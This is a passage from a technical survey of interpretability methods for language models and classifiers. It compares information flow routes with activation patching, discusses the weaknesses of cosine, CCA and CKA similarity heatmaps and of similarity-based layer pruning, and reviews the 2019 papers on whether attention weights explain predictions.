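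Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) turned the method into an interactive display, the *LM Transparency Tool*. It draws the route for a chosen prediction and lets users adjust the threshold. Clicking on an attention link shows which head was mostly responsible, with its attention map next to a map of its contributions. Each row of the contribution map sums to the head's importance at that position, so a head that did little there has a faint row. The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. They tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

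### How routes compare with patching

Finding Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes takes less compute than activation patching because it doesn't require swapping states between runs. On 50 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary", their method took 5 seconds, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes.

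This hundredfold difference applies to a search that patches links one after another. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a faster approximation, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every link from two forward passes and one backward pass. They also credit information flow routes with needing no comparison sentence and avoiding self-repair, in which other components compensate for the one a researcher has disturbed.

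The two methods also differ in that a route shows what went into a hidden state, whereas patching shows what made the difference between two inputs. In GPT-2, the routes for the Mary-and-John sentences included most of the heads that patching had found, along with general-purpose heads such as previous-token heads. The general-purpose heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names.

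The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of the second input. In another task, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier patching study used a starting year ending in 01 for comparison. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for that comparison too, since a model still has to find a number above 01. Those heads became less important when the comparison year ended in 00. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile. Such sensitivity is also expected of any method that measures a difference, so the comparison input belongs in any report of the result.

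*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether the links a method ranks highest are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour. It keeps the top-ranked links, replaces the others with their values from a different input, and repeats this with different numbers of links kept. A score of 0 means the reduced model matches the full one at every number tested.

| Model and task | Information flow routes | Random ranking | Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients |
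|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary-and-John sentences | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary-and-John sentences | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes beat a random ranking in 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, sometimes by as little as 0.02, and did worse in the other three. The test favours methods that use comparison inputs, because its scoring also uses them. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to assume that the links in a route are the ones the answer depended on.

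Newer ranking methods mostly build on edge attribution patching. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both keep its overall procedure and change how it computes gradients.

### Newer graphs

Several recent projects still trace routes but change what the links connect. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) applies information flow routes to models that compose music. Before scoring a link between two positions, it adds up what all the heads in a layer carry from one to the other, so opposing contributions cancel. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses a graph of token positions and layers to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents.

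*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies a similar idea to the tokens a model generates. An existing method first scores how much each generated token depended on the tokens before it. The paper's method, CAGE, then passes these scores back along the chain, so that a prompt token gets credit for contributing to an intermediate step that led to the answer. Scoring the answer against the prompt alone would miss this indirect influence.

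Other graphs link features instead of whole hidden states, so they come closer to showing what information the model moved. Many still freeze the attention weights, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), so they don't explain why a head attended where it did.

A small graph can also look more complete than it is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components and traces how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." Six components were enough to recover the prediction, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But this small graph failed under adversarial masking, where the masks on the excluded components are chosen to do the most damage. Withstanding that took a graph of about 150 components. For the matching sentence about a prince, even a graph of 160 components was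 incomplete, since adversarial masking lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383.

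## Comparing hidden states across layers

Similarity heatmaps show how much hidden states resemble one another, but not which positions and blocks fed into them. To compare layers, a researcher records the states of the same tokens at every layer and draws a square grid with one row and one column per layer. To compare tokens, the researcher uses the states from one layer and gives each token a row and a column. A bright cell means high similarity in both plots, but what counts as similar depends on the measure.

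### Three measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. For a heatmap of layers, researchers usually compute the cosine between each token's states in the two layers and average over tokens. This works within one model because every layer writes to the same residual stream, but not between two models, because entry 5 of a vector in one has no connection with entry 5 in the other.

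Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids that problem. Put the states of $n$ tokens in one layer into the rows of a matrix $X$, put their states in another layer into $Y$, and subtract the mean from each column. CCA finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the narrower layer has $p$ columns, this gives $p$ correlations $\rho_k$, which a common summary combines as

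$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\rho_k^2$$

Any invertible linear transformation of either layer leaves the canonical correlation analysis (CCA) score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers at least as wide as the number of examples. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 entries each, so on a text of 500 tokens CCA would normally find a perfect match between any two of its layers.

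They proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares how the tokens relate to one another in each layer. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens in one layer, and $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, which works out as

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

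where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a layer or rescaling all of it leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction does not.

Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1. The table compares it with altered copies of itself.

| Change to the copy | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all the states | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply the smaller feature by 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
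| Replace the smaller feature with an unrelated one of equal variance | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

CCA weights both features equally regardless of their variance, so the change in scale doesn't affect it. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so it barely changes when the small feature is lost, even if a later layer depends on that feature. Adding a hundred copies of the small feature would also lower CKA to 0.71, though the copies add no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features, redundant features and unequal scaling among the things that distort raw CKA scores.

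### Reading a heatmap of layers

Hidden states in neighbouring layers nearly always look similar. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the layers of LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps. The paper's cosine similarity and CKA heatmaps are both brightest along the diagonal and fade as the layers get further apart.

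The residual stream would produce a bright diagonal even if the layers had nothing to do with each other. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The cosine between the states after layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{l+1}{m+1}}$$

This gives a similarity of 0.82 between layers 1 and 2, and 0.96 between layers 11 and 12. The late layers look more alike even though each adds as much as an early layer, because the hidden state is longer by then and an addition of the same size changes its direction less. A smooth diagonal that brightens towards the end is therefore weak evidence that the late layers do little.

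A square block with sharp edges is more interesting, since a steady sum wouldn't produce one. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looks for such edges in language models to help choose layers for speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation. If $M_l$ is the row of CKA scores between layer $l$ and every layer, the transition score is

$$\delta_l = \|M_{l+1} - M_l\|_2$$

and large peaks mark the boundaries between blocks.

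*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows how to check what a block of similar layers means. In an image classifier eight times as deep as the baseline, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, as measured by CKA. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the states of each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The extra layers did little to refine the representation, and the network was less accurate than one only twice as deep as the baseline (91.9 against 95.0 per cent).

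The same work found a chequered heatmap for a residual network, because states recorded after each addition to the running sum resembled one another but states recorded inside the blocks did not. Plots of transformer states should therefore specify where in the layer the vectors were recorded. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records 11 sites per layer and compares every site with every other. For a 32-layer model, this gives a 352-by-352 grid. CKA can compare sites even when their widths differ.

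Different measures can give different results for the same pair of layers. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compared the vectors entering the first layer of a small vision transformer with the model's final output. CKA was 0.58, while the correlation between matching entries was 0.05. The two layers arrange their inputs in partly similar ways but along different directions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that common measures give conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

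Kornblith's group tested similarity measures by training ten copies of an image classifier from different starting weights and checking whether each layer's best match in another copy was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while the CCA variants did so 1.4 to 15.1 per cent of the time. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, so the gap is specific to the classifier's architecture.

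Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computes CKA between 14 language models on 800 problems, using the last token of each prompt, and reports that models can have similar representations but differ in their reasoning.

### Do tokens grow alike with depth?

Each attention layer averages over earlier positions, so many layers of averaging could leave every token with the same state. Multiplying GPT-2's attention maps together without the residual stream gives a result close to this, with nearly all the weight on the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* concludes that this collapse does not occur when the residual stream is included. Products of attention maps ignore the value vectors and feed-forward blocks, so they describe mixing between positions and not the hidden states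 themselves.

A heatmap of cosine similarities between token states can make them look nearly identical when they are still distinct. If all tokens acquire a common component of length 10, while their individual parts have length 3 and are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between any two tokens is 0.92. Subtracting the average state first brings it down to about zero. Brunner and colleagues could still recover the right input word from 93 per cent of BERT's last-layer states, which also shows that tokens can stay distinct after a lot of mixing.

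### How the training objective changes the path

The best-known account of how a token's state develops is *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019). It compares transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights, trained on three different tasks: predicting the next word, restoring masked words (as BERT does) and translating. For translation, it examines only the part of the model that reads the source sentence.

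To estimate how much information a hidden state carries about its own input word, researchers collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted the states in each layer into 10,000 clusters, and measured the mutual information between cluster and word. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In the next-word model, information about the current word fell steadily with depth while information about the next word grew. The translation model also lost information about the current word, but much more slowly. In the masked-word model, information about the current word fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The researchers describe the first phase as encoding the context and the second as reconstructing the token, which requires information from other positions.

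One comparison used a weighted form of CCA on more than 100,000 tokens. Models with different objectives differed far more than models with different starting weights, and the masked-word and translation models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. The change between successive layers shrank steadily in the translation model but not in the other two.

These models were small by current standards, so the exact layers are of historical interest. The comparison still shows that a heatmap from an encoder such as BERT is a poor guide to a model that generates text, because the hidden states of the two kinds of model develop differently even with the same architecture and data.

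### Two ways cosine similarity misleads

Suppose a token's state has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The new state has length $\sqrt{104}$, so the cosine between the old and new states is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.98$$

The similarity score is the same whether later layers make no use of the added vector or the whole answer depends on it. If the next block reads only that direction, the layer has changed the block's input from 0 to 2, even though the heatmap shows almost no change.

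Averaging over tokens can hide a large change to a few of them. If a layer leaves the hidden states of 99 per cent of tokens unchanged and rotates those of the other 1 per cent, perhaps the digits in a sum, by 90 degrees, the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is still 0.99.

The opposite error occurs when two states share one huge entry, as massive activations can cause. Let both states have an entry of 1,000, and let their remaining parts have length 30 and be at right angles. Then

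$$\cos = \frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}000^2 + 30^2} \approx 0.9991$$

Even if the remaining parts pointed in opposite directions, the cosine would be 0.998. Without the shared entry, it would be 0 for orthogonal remaining parts and −1 for opposite ones.

Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, the first token's state keeps nearly the same direction through the layers after the massive activation appears at layer 7. This direction also hardly varies between texts from different tasks. A heatmap based on that token would make those layers, and the different texts, look almost identical.

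CKA subtracts column means, which removes an entry that all tokens share but not one that only a single token has. If one token in 100 has an entry of 1,000 in both layers, CKA between the layers will be above 0.99 even when the other entries are unrelated. Redrawing any similarity plot without the first token, and then without the largest entries, is a useful check on whether the pattern depends on them.

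### Redrawing a CKA map at will

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far a single outlier can lower the score. Take $n$ centred states, copy them, and move one state $\hat{x}$ in the copy further and further away. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

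where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions (1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and more as it spreads out). With 10,000 states, an outlier that started at typical length and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the states are identical.

They also tested CKA by moving whole groups of points. In an artificial test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube without changing its shape. CKA soon fell below 0.2. They then took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 pictures and moved some of those states in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA quickly dropped to zero, even though one linear classifier could sort both the original and the altered states with over 90 per cent accuracy.

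High CKA scores can also be uninformative. The early layers of a trained image classifier scored high against those of an untrained network and those of a network that had memorised random labels, even though the filters in these layers were very different. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful baseline for any claim that two trained models have learned the same thing.

In one test, the researchers continued training an image classifier to keep its outputs the same while matching a heatmap of their choice. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as different as possible. They also produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent.

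The network whose layers had been made alike had pushed its representations of some images of one class far from the rest. It was not explicitly trained to do this, but the paper's formula shows that CKA is sensitive to this kind of shift.

Davari and colleagues used the same method to remove the large blocks from the heatmaps of wide networks. The map of a network five times the normal width became almost the same as that of the normal network, and the wide network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 93.2 per cent. Earlier work had taken the blocks to mean that many layers in wide networks learn much the same representation. Davari and colleagues cite a later study that traced the blocks to a few dominant data points.

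These results don't make every published CKA plot wrong, as Davari and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular heatmap. But they do show that we can't infer what a network can do from the map alone. The researchers recommend using several measures and saying which notion of similarity each one captures.

### Deleting the layers that change least

Many methods for shrinking language models assume that a layer is safe to delete if its output closely resembles its input. They score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over tokens from a sample of text, and delete the layers with the lowest scores.

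In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted about 25 per cent of the layers of four models in this way, then trained the shortened models on answers generated by the original models. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept.

| Model | Multiple-choice tests (average of seven) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval+) | Code (MBPP+) | Summaries (XSUM) |
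|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

Multiple-choice scores mostly held up, but scores on mathematics and code fell sharply. Summary quality held up in three models but not in Mistral. The first column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. On WinoGrande, which offers two options per question, Llama would have kept about 68 per cent of its score by guessing.

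The deletions also impaired arithmetic that didn't need a long written solution. Shrestha and colleagues tested the models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require only a one-digit answer, and average accuracy fell to 29 per cent after the deletions. Further training brought Llama back to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent originally. One shortened model set out a word problem correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364.

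Deleting a single layer caused different failures depending on the model and the layer. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to match brackets when writing code. Without layer 24, Mistral gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. Llama's arithmetic was most sensitive to the removal of layers near the middle.

Retraining all the parameters of a shortened Llama on GSM8K's training problems only partly repaired the damage. Its score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the original model. Removing only two layers did less harm, and the models tested kept roughly 85 to 90 per cent of their performance.

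Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested the assumption by deleting one layer at a time. They compared the similarity score with the change in accuracy for 28 middle layers of three models on ten datasets. Deleting layers that changed their input more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo was among the layers that changed their input least, yet deleting it cut accuracy by 66 per cent on average.

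They also report that the similarity score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This figure exaggerates the problem because exact agreement is a strict test. Random ranks for 28 layers would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6 per cent, is more useful.

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that, for any dataset without repeated inputs, they can construct a transformer that answers every question correctly but gets every one wrong when the lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer makes a tiny change to the hidden state that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

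Similarity scores also do not show how a layer's importance varies between tasks. The same layers look unimportant on a similarity plot for every dataset, but deleting layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41 per cent on a mathematics dataset and by about 1 per cent on a code dataset. In Mistral, deleting layer 23 raised accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25 per cent.

Gromov and colleagues chose which layers to delete by similarity and concluded that reasoning needs nearly all of a model's layers. Hinostroza and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B but chose layers by their measured effect on accuracy. The model stayed above 75 per cent accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, after losing 22 per cent of its layers. The earlier result was partly due to choosing layers by similarity.

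Similarity remains popular because it is fast to compute. Choosing a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers to remove took about 9 minutes by cosine similarity and 4.6 hours by accuracy. Before any retraining, the model averaged 59.5 across eight tests when layers were chosen by similarity and 67.5 when they were chosen by accuracy, compared with 70.0 for the full model. Both methods used a separate selection of layers for each test, based on that test's training questions.

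Retraining nearly erased the difference, and even deleting a random quarter of the layers gave competitive results. Good performance after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a similarity plot showed which layers were unimportant.

### Information present and information used

These similarity scores don't show what a hidden state contains. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare small language models, notes that the measure doesn't identify which features two models share. To look for a particular property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from hidden states. If a probe can correctly predict from a state whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural, the state contains that information.

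A probe can detect differences that similarity scores miss. Davari and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding's group, who removed the directions with the least variance from a set of states. Probe accuracy dropped significantly, but the CKA score hardly changed.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Voita and colleagues cite a study in which a probe identified the input word better from untrained recurrent networks than from trained ones. The untrained networks had not learned to use the word, but the probe could still identify it because their random weights had not erased it.

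We can test whether a model uses information by removing it from the hidden state. Suppose a state has two entries, both 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The model chooses between "are" and "is" using only the sign of the first entry.

| State passed on | Probe on first entry | Probe on second entry | Model's choice of verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries intact | Always right | Always right | Always right |
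| Second entry set to zero | Always right | At chance | Always right |
| First entry set to zero | At chance | Always right | At chance |

Before the removal, the two probes are equally accurate, so their accuracy does not show that the model ignores the second entry. Only setting each entry to zero shows this.

The choice of what to remove also affects what the test can show. A probe trained on both entries might give them equal weight. Removing the probe's direction would then set both entries to zero and disrupt the model's choice of verb. That would show that the model needs information in that direction, but not that it uses both copies.

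The same gap affects claims about when a model decides. *Convergence Without Understanding* divides each model's layers into stages before and after a decision, and places the decision at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. The probe might do this by detecting how easy the question is, long before the model has settled on an answer.

Voita and colleagues point out that a token's state helps predict the output at its own position and also supplies information for building the states of other tokens. Removing a property from the last token's final state could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used that property earlier, at another position.

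## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

An attention map can highlight a word that made no difference to the model's prediction. One way to check is to change the attention weights and see whether the prediction changes. Three papers did this in 2019, and researchers still cite them for and against reading attention maps as explanations. All three tested small text classifiers, mostly recurrent or convolutional, with one or two attention layers near the output. None of these models was a transformer, so the papers' numbers are not estimates for a modern language model.

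### The classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state $h_t$ per word. An attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no question, the predicted probability of "yes" is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

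where $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score $s_t$ measures how strongly state $t$ would push towards "yes" on its own.

These models have no residual stream, parallel heads or later attention layers. Everything the output layer receives has passed through a single set of attention weights, so their attention maps should be easier to interpret than a transformer's. The main complication is that the BiLSTM mixes information across words before the attention step, so each hidden state may depend on the whole text.

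### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used two. One is the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word and records how far the prediction moves. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by the other measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

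$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings.

The table gives average values for five of their tasks. Where it shows a range, the range spans the averages for the two classes the model could predict. The averaging encoder is a simpler model that processes each word without context.

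| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

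Across all tasks, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference arose because the BiLSTM mixes information across words. A weight on its fifth state is a weight on a state that other words have influenced, whereas the averaging encoder's fifth state represents only the fifth word. Column labels in attention maps for a transformer's later layers have the same problem, because each label names one token but other tokens have influenced the state at that position.

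Kendall's tau may exaggerate the disagreement. In a review of 179 words, most pairs are of two words that hardly matter, so their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, the tau between those two was at least 0.2 higher than the tau between either one and attention. The one exception was the comparison between leave-one-out and attention on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

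A more basic objection is that agreement between measures is a poor test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who pointed out that the test assumes one of the measures is nearly right and found little correlation among a range of such measures. A low tau shows that two rankings disagree, but not which is wrong. It is enough to rule out treating attention, gradients and deletion as interchangeable ways of finding the important words.

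### Would other weights have given the same answer?

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out on the map, and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by only 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight.

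They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. The permitted change was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \alpha')$$

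where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. The search often got close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

The formula for $\hat y$ shows when this is possible. Suppose three states have scores of 5, 6 and 8. Putting all the weight on one state gives a probability of 0.993, 0.998 or 0.9997, respectively. Any other weighting gives a probability between the lowest and highest of these, so changing the weights can't change the prediction by as much as 0.01. If the scores are −5, −5 and 8 instead, moving the weight off the third state reverses the prediction.

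When the model classified a hospital note as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal, and very different weights that preserved the prediction were hard to find. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are strong evidence of diabetes. Notes classified as not diabetic have no such words, and alternative weights that preserved the prediction were easy to find.

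"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that a researcher can't say the model made a prediction because it attended in a particular way. The paper also notes two weaknesses in its argument. The model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

### Erasing what the model attends to

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, however those states relate to the original words. The classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences, and for these the tests covered only the second layer.

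In one test, researchers erased a hidden state by setting its attention weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one, and running the output layer again. They did this for the state with the highest weight and, separately, for one picked at random. Erasing the highest-weight state nearly always changed the output more than erasing the random one. The exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close and both effects were small.

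Changes in the model's decision were much rarer. The table shows results for models with recurrent encoders that attend to sentences.

| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence changes the decision (%) | Neither erasure changes it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 87.7 |

In 1 to 3 per cent of cases, only the random erasure changed the decision. So erasing the highest-weighted sentence is much more likely to change the decision than erasing a random one, but it usually doesn't, even though most of these texts have ten sentences or fewer. This may be because the evidence is spread out. A question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic.

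Serrano and Smith erased states one at a time, from the highest attention weight to the lowest, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with three others: a random order, an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and an order based on the product of that gradient and the weight.

Erasing states in order of attention can take more steps to change the answer than erasing them in order of gradient. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 0.1, 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.45, so the answer is "yes". If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 after each erasure, erasing the first state, which has the most attention, raises the sum to 0.8. Erasing the second instead lowers it to −0.21 and changes the answer. The gradient ranking starts with the second state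 because its score is the highest, so it needs one erasure where the attention ranking needs two.

The attention order often did better than the random order but much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with recurrent or convolutional encoders, the gradient order gave a smaller decision-changing set than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. These results show that the attention order often isn't the best possible, though the gradient order may not be either.

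The encoder made a large difference here too. When a model used a recurrent encoder and attended over hundreds of words, its decision often stayed the same until most of the words were removed. The decision changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, which let each state draw only on nearby words. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The recurrent encoder had apparently copied the evidence into many states, so no short list of them could explain the decision.

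Later accounts sometimes confuse these papers. Kadem and Zheng credit Serrano and Smith with finding a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance. That is close to what Jain and Wallace measured, whereas Serrano and Smith compared orders of erasure. The difference matters because an erasure test doesn't assume that gradients measure importance correctly. It uses gradients to propose an order, then compares that order with others by their effect on the model's decision.

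### The argument from non-uniqueness

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. They first objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and the rest of the model learned its parameters alongside that layer. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce all the replacements.

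An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so its weights can vary in 178 independent ways. The search had to preserve only one number, which left it a lot of freedom. Shuffling the weights was much more disruptive in the CNN task, where the model has to pick one name out of many.

Their second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one explanation without it being the only one. Suppose a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, and either remark would be enough for a negative verdict. A model that attends to "dull" would reach the same verdict if its attention moved to "badly acted", but "dull" may still have contributed when the model attended to it.

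This objection shows that the weights could have played a part in the prediction even if other weights would have produced the same one. It doesn't support the stronger claim that people often read into a heatmap, which is that the model gave its answer because it attended to certain tokens rather than others. That claim implies that attending to other tokens would have changed the answer, and experiments with alternative weights test exactly that. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that requiring uniqueness is reasonable if you want a faithful explanation, but unreasonable if a plausible one is enough.

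### Four tests of learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of BiLSTM on six of the original classification tasks. In one test, they froze attention at uniform weights throughout training. They reasoned that if the model does as well without learned attention, its learned weights are unlikely to explain its predictions. On the two news tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both tasks.

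Uniform weights did little damage on the hockey-or-baseball task, which had produced the lowest correlation between attention and gradients. They did the most damage on Diabetes, which had produced the highest. Some of the most striking evidence against attention as an explanation therefore came from a model whose performance depended little on its attention weights. The uniform test didn't cover question answering, so it doesn't account for the low correlations there.

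Another test measured ordinary variation by training eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. Their attention weights were similar for short film-review sentences (SST) but differed widely for notes without a diabetes diagnosis. Large divergence on those notes therefore doesn't require adversarial training, which makes the adversarial result less surprising. This variation is also a reason for caution, because retraining the model could produce a different heatmap for the same text.

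For a fairer adversary, they trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while moving away from its attention weights. Its loss on each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

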